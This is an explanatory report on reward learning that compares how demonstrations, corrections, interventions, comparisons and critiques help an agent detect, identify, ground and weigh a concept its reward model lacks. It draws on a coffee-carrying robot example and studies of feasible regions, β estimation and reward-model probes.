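# Which kinds of human feedback reveal concepts an agent is missing

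## What it means for an agent to be missing a concept

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an artificial agent infers what people want from what they do and say, instead of following an objective that a programmer fully specified. The agent might be a robot arm or a language model, and the evidence might be a demonstration of the task, a push on the robot while it moves, a choice between two answers or a written complaint. The agent uses this evidence to build a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour the person would like better. It then looks for the behaviour with the highest number.

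Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. The agent may give the wrong importance to something it can measure, which is a weight error. Or it may have a concept gap, meaning that the person cares about something the agent does not measure at all, so no choice of weights will make the rule right. A concept (or feature) is any property of a situation or an output that the agent can compute and use in judging it. Feedback that quickly repairs a weight error can be nearly useless for a concept gap, and an outside observer can easily confuse the two.

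### A robot with a cup of coffee

In an example adapted from an experiment in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carries coffee across a table. The arm can compute three properties of a path: its speed, its distance to the table top and its distance to a laptop. The user also cares how close the cup comes to their body, because hot coffee could spill on them, but the arm can't compute that distance.

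The usual model of reward in this literature is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · speed + w₂ · table distance + w₃ · laptop distance

The user's true reward has a fourth term, w₄ · body distance. The robot's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can produce by changing w₁, w₂ and w₃. This set does not include the user's reward unless w₄ is zero.

Suppose three paths are open to the arm, with these values in arbitrary units:

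| Path | Speed | Table distance | Laptop distance | Body distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Around the user | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The robot starts with weights of 1 for speed, −1 for table distance (lower is better) and 0.5 for laptop distance. The direct path scores 3.5 and the other two score 2.5, so the robot takes the direct path.

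Suppose instead that a user cares a great deal about the laptop and not at all about body distance, with a true laptop weight of 2. For this user the three paths are worth 5, 7 and 4, and the robot has made a weight error. A little more data corrects it, because any feedback that favours staying farther from the laptop raises w₃, and the robot changes its route once w₃ passes 1.

The coffee-shy user has the same weights as the robot for speed, table and laptop, but also puts a weight of 2 on body distance, which gives the paths values of 5.5, 4.5 and 8.5. The robot again takes the direct path, which is wrong for this user even though all three of the robot's weights are correct. Suppose the user repeatedly demonstrates the path around themselves. The only difference the robot can compute between that path and the direct one is that the demonstrated path is slower. To rank it above the direct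 path, the robot needs a negative w₁, and to rank it above the path around the laptop as well, it also needs a negative w₃. Some weights therefore reproduce what the user wants at this table, but in the next room they will make the robot choose slower paths and hold coffee near laptops.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures this danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. It is the length of the part of the true weight vector that lies in directions the learner cannot observe, divided by the length of the whole vector. For the coffee-shy user, the weights (1, −1, 0.5, 2) have length 2.5 and the unobserved part has length 2, so the risk is 0.8. For the laptop user, it is zero. Even if the learner matches its teacher perfectly on everything it can measure, its shortfall in true reward can still be as large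 as the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between the two behaviours in the full set of features. More demonstrations improve the match only on what the learner measures.

In their example, a strip of five cells has rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. A perfect teacher goes straight to the right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this from going left and moving between the first two, so it may do that when it tries to copy the teacher.

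Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits what a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them. Even if a neural network replaced the weighted sum, two paths with the same values for the speed, table and laptop features would still get the same reward.

When a robot lacks a concept, real demonstrations can also lead it to put the wrong weight on a concept it has. In the 2020 experiment, twelve people guided an arm by hand while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not represent. From one starting position, the robot could explain their paths only poorly. From another, some paths happened to avoid the laptop as well, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that its teacher wanted to protect the laptop.

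### How a choice becomes evidence

People are not perfectly consistent, so a robot needs some model of how their choices relate to what they want. Most of the work on this subject uses the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model. It gives the probability that a person picks option *a* from a set of options as

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b)),

where the sum runs over every option *b* in the set, including *a*. Better options are exponentially more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks them: at β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always taking the best. Asked to choose between the path around themselves (worth 8.5) and the direct one (5.5), the coffee-shy user picks the former 95% of the time if β is 1, and only 57% of the time if β is 0.1. Multiplying all the weights by two and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged,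 so β means something only once the weights have a fixed overall length.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to invert the formula and infer the weights from the observed choice, raising its belief in weights that made the choice likely and lowering its belief in the others. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the same formula applies to much more than explicit choices, provided one can say what else the person could have done.

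With its starting weights and β = 1, the robot predicts a 27% chance that the user will prefer the path that goes around them. When the user prefers it every time, the robot can explain this by changing its weights towards a dislike of speed, or by lowering β, which treats the user as erratic. Neither adds body distance to the model. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the reward functions in the hypothesis space, so a reward function outside the space starts at zero and stays there. A low β can still serve as a warning, which is the idea behind what Bobu and colleagues call situational confidence.

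### Five kinds of feedback

Suppose a language model drafts replies to customer complaints. Its supervisor cares whether a reply blames the customer, but the model's reward does not represent this.

| Kind | What the person does | Coffee robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | Guides the arm from start to finish | Writes the full reply |
| Correction | Changes part of the behaviour or output | Pushes the arm outward as it passes, then lets go | Deletes the sentence about not reading the manual |
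| Intervention | Stops the agent or takes over | Hits the stop button as the cup nears a sleeve | Halts the draft mid-sentence and finishes it by hand |
| Pairwise comparison | Says which of two is better, without a reason | Watches two recorded runs and picks one | Picks the second of two drafts |
| Critique | Says in ordinary language what is wrong or right | "That's too close to me" | "This sounds as if it were her fault" |

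The literature classifies these kinds of feedback differently. Roboticists often call a spoken complaint a "language correction", but this report counts it as a critique because the person describes the fault without changing the motion. The user chooses when to push the robot or press its stop button, but only the push has a direction. From a button press, the robot learns only when the user intervened and that they preferred a halt to whatever was coming next.

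### Four steps of repair

Robot-learning papers commonly separate choosing the features from setting their weights, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does. To compare kinds of feedback, it helps to split the first task into three steps (detect, identify and ground), with weigh as the fourth.

To detect a missing concept, the robot has to notice that its measurements leave something out, and not mistake the user's pushes for clumsiness. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) warns that this mistake is most likely when the hypothesis space is rich, because some hypothesis will then explain almost any single push, and the gap only shows when no hypothesis explains a varied set of them.

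The agent must next identify which concept it is missing. A user who pushes the robot's arm outward may be thinking of their body, their sleeve, or the phone at their elbow. All three are consistent with that one push, but they imply different corrections once the phone moves.

Then the robot has to ground the concept, which means learning to compute it in new situations, such as when the user is standing or has a child on their lap. For this it needs a function from camera images to centimetres as well as the words "distance to the user". Some repairs can start at this step, when the robot already represents the right property but does so badly, perhaps by measuring the distance to the chair rather than to the user.

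Last, the robot has to weigh the concept, and find out that body distance deserves a 2 and not a 0.2.

A kind of feedback can help with one step but contribute little to the next. The comment "That's too close to me" does much to identify the concept but doesn't supply the function or the weight. A hundred comparisons might determine the weight to two decimal places, but only if somebody has already supplied the function.

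### The same gap in a large network

Large networks have no list of features to check. A reward model, the network that scores answers while a language model trains, turns a prompt and an answer into thousands of unlabeled internal numbers called activations. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such models, Nadaf (2026) writes the last step, which computes the score, as r = w · h + b, where h is the list of final activations (4,096 of them in one model Nadaf examined), w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. This is the same formula as the coffee robot's, except that the network learned the features itself.

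A model can therefore miss a property in two ways. If the property is absent from h, the model has a true concept gap. If the property is present in h but w gives it almost no influence on the score, the model has a weight error, which data about weights can repair. The two cases look the same from the model's answers alone.

"Present" needs some care, since a camera image of the kitchen contains the user's body, if only as pixels. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) offers a stricter test, under which a representation is well aligned if a simple linear transformation of it recovers what the human attends to and if it has few extra dimensions. Raw pixels meet neither condition.

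Researchers apply a similar test to language models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict human judgements from a model's frozen activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) probed 50 language models that judge which of two answers is better, using a benchmark designed to make the worse answer more attractive. The models' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, and the probes' predictions 84.6%. Length may explain much of that difference, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. A more reliable figure is the 68.6% that the probes reached after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features; with shuffled labels, they reached 50.7%. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. In scalar reward models, too, a middle layer tracked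 the human labels better than the final score did.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the fluency of news summaries, and measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models' stated scores reached only −0.42 and −0.11, while probes on a few dozen internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60. The instructions may partly explain the stated scores' poor agreement, because they asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

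This does not hold everywhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in reading the activations on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A successful probe also shows only that information is recoverable, not that the model uses it. Reading w can also mislead. Nadaf ranked the components of two reward models by how much each added to the score, and again by the effect of swapping its activations. The two rankings were unrelated in one model and mildly opposed in the other. So in a large network it is often hard to tell which of the two errors is present.

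Another difference is that the coffee robot's list of features stays fixed while it learns, whereas training a network on comparisons can change h as well as w. Such training could therefore, in principle, create a new feature.

One view is that comparisons and demonstrations are enough to reveal a missing concept, given a flexible model and plenty of varied data. Others favour corrections and interventions, because people give them when the agent's behaviour departs from what they want. On this view, feedback that fits all of the agent's available hypotheses poorly shows that a concept is missing. A third view is that feedback about tasks is unsuitable, and that the agent must ask people to teach it the concept separately, before it learns any weights. The last view is that people should say what is missing, because they can name a concept in a sentence, while a movement or a choice gives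 only indirect evidence of it.

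## The view that comparisons and demonstrations are enough

On the first view, an agent needs no special kind of feedback to get past a missing concept. A person has one reward function in mind, and everything they do around the agent is evidence about it. Kinds of feedback differ only in how many wrong reward functions they rule out for a given amount of effort, which researchers can measure. Missing concepts are then an engineering problem, because an agent that learns from raw observations with a large network has no list of features that could be incomplete.

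### Every kind of feedback as a choice

The formal basis for this view is reward-rational choice, a framework from Jeon and colleagues. To interpret a piece of feedback, a designer has to specify the choice set, which is everything the person could have done, and the grounding function. The grounding function translates each option, such as a button press, into robot behaviour that a reward function can score, such as a path. For a perfectly reliable person (as β grows without limit), the Boltzmann formula reduces to inequalities requiring the behaviour that corresponds to the person's choice to score at least as high as the behaviour for every other option.

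| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour it stands for | Constraint on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path the person picks | Scores at least as high as the other path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path they show | Scores at least as high as every other path |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push | Scores at least as high as the result of any other push |
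| Stop | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | The path so far, then standing still | Scores at least as high as the path the robot was about to finish |

Language fits as well. "Avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug, but the robot can use the sentence only if it can already tell which paths those are.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a small grid containing a rug. The reward has three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. When a person compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice rules out the half of the possible weights that make going on the rug good. The robot learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same detour rules out more. Some of the paths the person could have shown never reach the goal, so the robot also learns that reaching it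 is good. Others graze the rug, so it learns that dirtying the rug is bad. A correction has nearly the same effect as the demonstration, but the robot learns nothing about the goal from it because every corrected path ends there.

Since all of these kinds of feedback are statements about the same reward, the robot can combine any mixture of them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which kind to ask for next by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated tests, it was best to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

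*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) reduces each correction to two sets of comparisons. The first compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, to capture how the person wanted the robot to change. The second compares the robot's actions before the correction with one another, to capture why the person stepped in at that moment.

### One demonstration can cut several times

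A version of the coffee robot with only two weights, w₁ for speed and w₂ for distance to the laptop, shows how the narrowing works. The user's true weights are 2 and 3, and the robot can choose from three paths.

| Path | Speed | Laptop distance | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Small detour | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Wide detour | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Every pair of weights is a point on a plane, and because doubling both weights changes no choice, it is enough to consider the points in a disc of radius one. Before any feedback, every point in the disc is possible. If the user says they prefer the small detour to the direct path, then 3w₁ + 3w₂ must be at least 4w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ w₁/2. The boundary w₂ = w₁/2 is a straight line through the centre of the disc, so exactly half of the disc remains possible.

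If the user demonstrates the small detour instead, the robot learns that this path is at least as good as the other two. That adds a second cut, w₂ ≤ 2w₁, and the two cuts leave a wedge 37 degrees wide, about a tenth of the disc. The user would have needed two comparisons to convey the same information.

However, the demonstration doesn't show which of the other two paths is worse. If the robot asks, the user says they prefer the wide detour to the direct path, which adds the constraint w₂ ≥ w₁ and halves the wedge to about 5% of the disc. Further perfect demonstrations at this table would never add that constraint, because the user would never demonstrate their second choice.

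The weights that survive all the cuts form the feasible region. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use its volume to compare kinds of feedback. They write Φ(ξ) for the features of a path ξ added up over its steps, with later steps counting for less. Each piece of feedback gives one or more constraints of the form

w · (Φ(better path) − Φ(worse path)) ≥ 0,

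and the feasible region is the set of all weight vectors w, of length at most one, that satisfy every constraint. A smaller volume means less ambiguity about the reward.

### Five queries and unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues first computed these regions for a small grid world with two features, using five randomly drawn queries of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. They then computed the regions for unlimited feedback of each kind. Comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

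The order changes for the same reason as in the two-weight example. A demonstration provides many constraints at once, but each only compares the best path with another from the same starting point. A comparison provides one constraint, but it can involve any two paths, so enough comparisons rank every path the robot could take.

Three propositions state that the region left by all possible comparisons lies inside each of the regions left by all demonstrations, all corrections and all stops, and has a strictly smaller volume. Each of the other kinds of feedback implies that one path is better than another, which a comparison could also express, so comparisons can impose every constraint that the others impose. The proof that the volume is strictly smaller assumes that at least one ranking of two paths does not already follow from the other kind of feedback. For corrections, this requires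 at least two starting positions, because corrections can express everything that comparisons can if the robot always starts from the same place.

There is also a lemma about stops. A stopped path and the path the robot would have completed are identical up to the moment of the stop, so the difference between them depends only on features of places on that one path. If the arm's path never goes near the user's phone, stopping the arm can't show how much the phone matters, but a comparison with a path that does go near it can. The ranking of stops below demonstrations comes from the regions computed for the grid, not from the propositions.

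The reversal holds in the limit of many queries. When Larian and colleagues varied the budget from one query to twenty, demonstrations left the smallest region every time, and the first demonstration produced most of the narrowing. Comparisons came close only at about fifteen queries, and corrections and stops levelled off with much larger regions. The low rank of corrections also depends on how they are modelled. In the table above, a person who corrects the robot chooses the best of all possible pushes, so one correction makes many cuts. Larian and colleagues compare the corrected path only with the original, which makes a single cut.

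A small feasible region also does not guarantee good behaviour. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues measured how far a robot's learned behaviour fell short of the best possible in a simulated grid world. Four demonstrations brought the shortfall close to zero. With comparisons, it levelled off above zero, even though the robot received up to 40 of them. Corrections did better than comparisons, despite ranking below them in the limit, and stops brought no steady improvement.

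### More feedback in the same room

Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the laptop stands where every possible path passes it at the same distance. The laptop term then adds the same amount to every path and cancels out of every comparison. The robot therefore learns nothing about w₂, however many questions the user answers.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If paths in a second environment differ in some direction of feature space in which no paths in the first differ, then some wrong weights satisfy every constraint the first environment could produce but violate one from the second. One can construct such weights by adding to the true weights a multiple of a direction at right angles to all the feature differences in the first environment. This changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses one in the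 second. Across 200 randomly generated layouts, the size of the region left by all the optimal demonstrations varied greatly.

Their remedy is an algorithm, HSCOT, that first selects the environments that add the most new constraints and then the most useful queries within them. They tested it on two families of 50 simulated environments, ten of which they held out for testing, against a baseline that drew the same number of queries at random. One family consisted of grids containing lava, with four hand-designed features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava and a small penalty per step. With HSCOT, every kind of feedback led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in the held-out environments. With random queries, behaviour fell short of optimal throughout the lava grids. Demonstrations needed the fewest environments there, 5.5 on average, and stops needed the most, at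 12.

In the lava grids, stops worked better than comparisons when the queries were random, contrary to the theoretical ranking. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered lava, which had by far the largest weight, so the stops were concentrated on the most important feature. Two randomly drawn paths rarely differed in their contact with lava, so most comparisons were wasted.

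This matters for concept gaps because someone has to choose which pairs to compare. HSCOT can choose well because its teacher knows the true weights, but an agent that lacks a concept doesn't have that knowledge to guide its choice.

### A network instead of a list of features

On this view, comparisons and demonstrations can help with a concept the agent lacks entirely if the reward can be any function of the raw observations. The argument that comparisons can impose every constraint the other kinds of feedback impose still holds, because it doesn't depend on the reward being a weighted sum. Suppose the coffee robot learns from camera images that show the user. Some pairs of paths it could ask about are alike in speed, table distance and laptop distance but differ in how close the cup comes to the user. A preference between two such paths contradicts every reward function that ignores body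 distance. A complete set of comparisons would therefore force a flexible enough learner to respond to body distance, even if nobody ever mentioned it.

I think this is a sound argument about the limit.

Even with unlimited data, comparisons and demonstrations are enough only if the property is visible in the raw input, pairs that reveal it occur in the data, and the data comes from sufficiently varied environments. The last condition follows from the theorem about single environments.

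Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how well networks learn from different kinds of feedback without a feature list. They simulated six kinds in ten environments, including running robots, a robot arm and highway driving. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They call the other two descriptive, though neither uses words. A "description" is the average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions, and a "descriptive preference" is a choice of the better of two clusters. For each kind, they trained a reward network on 10,000 items and then trained a new agent to maximise the network's scores.

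All six kinds of feedback could produce useful rewards, and in three environments some of them led to agents as good as the experts behind the simulated feedback. In others, such as the Swimmer and Ant robots, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, and other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptive feedback was also the most robust when the researchers added errors. Its success is hard to apply to people, however, because the simulation computed it directly from the true reward, as averages that a person would find difficult to supply.

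The learned rewards matched the true reward closely for most kinds of feedback, but less closely for demonstrations and corrections. Yet in the Humanoid environment, agents came close to expert level with rewards that matched the true one poorly, while in Ant, agents behaved in a mediocre way despite a close match. Good behaviour in the training environment is therefore weak evidence that a reward network has learned what the teacher cares about. Averaging the six reward networks did as well as the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, but no better than the average kind in Walker2d.

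*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the averaging with a single reward network that learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Each kind of feedback has its own probability model. The model for stops uses their timing, and treats a stop as more likely the more value the robot has lost so far. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal, the combined network scored between 95 and 100 in three grid worlds, while averaging separate networks scored 94 in one of them and about 50 in the other two.

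No single kind of feedback scored best in every task. In a grid with a cliff, 256 stops scored 84, one demonstration scored 80 and 64 comparisons scored 59. In a grid with a trap, 64 comparisons scored 78, while the demonstration and the stops scored about 46 each. Combining all the kinds did not always help either, since demonstrations alone did better in a lunar-landing task.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, reports the closest test to the coffee robot's problem. Their reward is a small network that takes the state of the robot and its surroundings as input. For every demonstration or correction, the software generates slightly distorted copies of the motion and trains the network to score the person's version higher. Comparisons train the same network directly. With two inputs of each kind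 from simulated users, the network did about as well as a Bayesian learner that had all the relevant features from the start. Among versions that received six inputs of one kind, the version trained on corrections did best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the simulated user's ability to respond to what the robot had learned so far.

They also ran a study with fifteen people, five of whom taught a real robot arm to keep away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this distance, but after six inputs their method brought it closer to the ideal motion than three rival methods that also worked without features. This is direct evidence that a network can learn to act on an unlisted concept from ordinary feedback, but weaker evidence that the network grounded the concept, because a network that had only learned to avoid one region of the workspace could have passed the same test.

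### What the rankings take for granted

The main objection to this view is that its rankings assume the teacher and learner share the same features. Larian and colleagues define the true reward as a weight vector over the learner's own features, so the true weights always lie in the feasible region. A smaller region means the learner is closer to the true reward only if the region contains the true weights.

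The two-weight robot shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a second user gives speed a weight of 3, laptop distance a weight of 1 and body distance, which the robot can't compute, a weight of 1. The body distance is 1 for the direct path, 3 for the small detour and 1 for the wide detour, which makes the paths' total values to this user 14, 15 and 8.

The user demonstrates the small detour and, when asked, says that they prefer the direct path to the wide detour. From this the robot infers that w₂ lies between half of w₁ and the whole of it. That region covers about 5% of the disc, the same as for the first user. But this user's true w₂ is a third of w₁, which the robot has ruled out. The robot has the answer to every question it could ask at this table, and the answers were all honest and consistent with each other. With more paths to compare, there might have been no weights that fitted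 all the answers, which would at least have been a warning.

Mehta and Losey observed this kind of failure in simulation. They compared their network with a method that learns weights for a fixed list of features. Each of 500 simulated users gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When the list contained all three relevant features, the fixed-list method did better than the network. When one feature was missing, the fixed-list method's behaviour got worse with more comparisons, because it treated them as evidence about the two features it had. The network did better in that case. In other simulations with missing features, it also outperformed a method that has people teach the features separately.

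These results support learning from raw observations rather than from an incomplete list, but they don't show which kinds of feedback best expose a missing concept. The simulated teachers judged behaviour by rewards computed from the same states the networks received, and the experiments measured the final reward or behaviour, not whether a network had learned to represent a new property.

Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't remove the difficulty. The method that Jeon and colleagues propose favours questions whose answers would best separate the robot's current hypotheses. If two paths differ only in body distance, and none of the hypotheses uses body distance, each hypothesis predicts that the user is equally likely to pick either path. The expected information from asking is then zero, so the robot ranks this question last, even though it would expose the missing concept.

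## The view that corrections and interventions expose the gap

A robot that lacks a concept is unlikely to ask the question that would reveal it, but on this view people expose the gap anyway by stepping in unprompted when the robot does something they dislike. The coffee robot takes the direct path because no other path scores higher under its current reward. If the user grabs the arm halfway, they disliked the robot's best plan enough to interrupt it, so the reward is probably wrong in some way that matters near that place and time. A demonstration given before the robot has moved isn't aimed at a mistake like this, and in a comparison the user can only react to the two paths offered.

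The robot can't tell from a push alone what kind of mistake it has made, since it may already measure distance from the laptop but give it too little weight. It has to check whether any setting of its weights would make the push sensible. If so, it can adjust its weights towards that setting. Otherwise, the user is probably responding to something the robot doesn't measure. Bobu and colleagues turned this check into a calculation.

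### Testing whether any hypothesis fits

Many reward-learning methods fix the value of β, the parameter for how reliably people pick the better option, in advance. The robot can then account for a person's behavior only by changing the reward weights. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β along with the weights, and this estimate is the robot's situational confidence. The estimate is high for a set of weights if the person chooses well according to them, and low for every set if the person's choices look random under all of them.

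For demonstrations, the robot starts with 19 possible weight vectors and nine possible values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and treats every combination as equally likely. It uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate the probability of the demonstrated path under each combination, compared with 1,500 other paths through the same space, and then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector, the robot can flag the input as one it doesn't understand.

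The coffee robot's three possible paths are enough to show the effect. All three have the same table distance, so only speed and laptop distance matter. Suppose the robot considers only weights of zero or more. The table gives the probability of a demonstrated path for several weights and values of β.

| Demonstrated path | Speed weight | Laptop weight | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
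| Around the laptop | 0 | 1 | 33% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Around the user | 1 | 0 | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Around the user | 0 | 1 | 33% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Around the user | 0.71 | 0.71 | 33% | 20% | 6% |

Under at least one hypothesis, the demonstrated path around the laptop becomes more probable as β rises. But whatever non-negative weights the robot tries, the demonstrated path around the user is most probable at β = 0, where the model treats the user as moving the arm at random.

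The warning depends heavily on which hypotheses the robot has. If it also considered negative weights, it could explain the detour as a preference for slow paths close to laptops. With weights of −0.71 on both features and β = 3, the path around the user has a probability of 81%, and the warning disappears. The 19 weight vectors in the experiment contained no negative numbers, partly because of limits in the path-planning software, so the robot couldn't reach this explanation.

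How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the setting. A robot doing a task with a person can stop and ask, while one working alone near someone who occasionally nudges it can ignore the nudge and carry on. Bayes' rule has much the same effect as ignoring the nudge, without needing a special rule, because at β = 0 the input is equally probable under every set of weights, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

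### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tried this on demonstrations from twelve people. Each person guided a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, with a laptop in the way. The robot represented efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The researchers knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant concept, because they had told people what to care about.

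When the instruction was to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. In the other two, the cup came too close to the laptop. Pooling all twelve made the robot more certain of the weights, but the most likely β fell to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. Clumsy demonstrations also lower β, even when no concept is missing.

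When they protected their own bodies instead, the robot's belief stayed spread almost evenly over the weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Pooling the demonstrations made the pattern clearer.

After the change of starting position described earlier, some of the body-avoiding paths looked like attempts to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations still produced low confidence. When all twelve people's demonstrations were pooled, the laptop hypothesis gained some support, but confidence was still lower than when people really were protecting the laptop. The pooled data gave some warning only because a few people avoided their bodies without also avoiding the laptop, so data from a single user who always took the laptop-avoiding path would have given no warning.

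The method can also err in the opposite direction. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best demonstration drops straight to the table and then slides along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as one normally does with coffee. The robot had the right concept, but one such demonstration left it uncertain, and it needed all twelve to find the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing concept from a wrong model of how people choose.

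### From one push to an estimate of β

A moving robot doesn't have time to check every combination of weights and β while someone pushes it, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort for physical corrections. They assume that people don't push harder than they need to.

The robot first works out how the push, u, would bend its planned path and computes its known features for the bent path. It then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. Because the feature values match, the weights contribute the same amount to both pushes and cancel out. The only difference left is the wasted effort, ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖², where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push.

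Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of the actual push is then approximately proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ · wasted effort),

where k is the number of components in a push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and λ sets how much people dislike effort. The first factor grows with β, because a more reliable person concentrates on a narrower range of good pushes. The second shrinks with β, because a reliable person wouldn't waste effort. The best estimate is the β that makes the product largest. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives k/(2β) = λ · wasted effort, or

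β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Suppose a simplified robot represents only the distance to the table. Pushes have a downward and a sideways component, so k = 2, and only the downward component changes that distance. Let λ = 1.

| What the user wants | Down | Sideways | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup lower | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| The cup farther from their body | 0.5 | 3 | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

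The two pushes are equally strong. In the first row, a person who wanted the cup lower could hardly have done it with less effort. In the second row, a gentle tap downward would have changed the cup's distance from the table just as much, so a wish to lower the cup explains the push poorly. A robot with a fixed β would still interpret the push as a mild request to move closer to the table.

The absolute size of β̂ means little because it depends on λ. Bobu and colleagues therefore calibrate β̂ by recording its values for pushes known to concern a feature the robot has and for pushes known to concern one it lacks. From a new β̂, the robot can then estimate the probability that its features explain the push. It scales the change to its weights by that probability, from no change at zero to the full change at one. Since people often disturb several features by accident, the robot makes a separate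 estimate for each feature.

The shortcut shares a weakness with the method for demonstrations. Suppose the user is leaning over the table and wants the cup away from their face. They would naturally push it straight down, which is also the most efficient way to bring it closer to the table. β̂ is therefore high, and the robot confidently but wrongly learns that the user wants the cup closer to the table.

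### Tests with real pushes

To check the estimator, Bobu and colleagues recruited another twelve people and asked them to correct one aspect of the robot's motion, such as the cup's distance to the table, its distance to the person or its tilt. The participants pushed the robot once per run, and it didn't learn from the pushes. Afterwards the researchers varied which features the software included, so that the same recorded push could count as explainable in one analysis and unexplainable in another.

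β̂ was significantly higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). Unexplainable pushes mostly gave values near zero, while explainable ones were higher on average but varied widely, since some people pushed more skilfully than others. The test shows that the averages differ. It doesn't give a detection rate, and a low value from a clumsy user could easily be a false alarm. The recordings also showed why the problem matters. Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would keep picking up preferences nobody had.

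In another study with twelve people, the robot learned during the interaction. It carried a cup too high above the table in two of the four tasks and held the cup at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot represented the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first saw the faulty and desired motions, then corrected the robot once while it used a fixed β and once while it estimated β.

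When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the final motion's feature values closer to those of the desired motion (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly, so the extra caution did no detectable harm. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot completed the task better or better understood what they wanted, which is unsurprising, because a robot that disregards a push about the cup's angle still lacks a feature for that angle.

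Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had already reported both correction studies, with the same main statistics, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), so the two papers count as one body of evidence on corrections. The 2020 paper added the demonstration study.

Both corrections and demonstrations produced low confidence when a concept was missing, but these results don't show that corrections work better. Different people gave the two kinds of feedback, and the estimators have little in common, since the one for demonstrations compares a whole path with 1,500 alternatives and the one for corrections compares a push with the smallest equivalent push. The argument for corrections is that people give them while the robot is making the mistake, so nobody has to plan a teaching session that happens to cover it.

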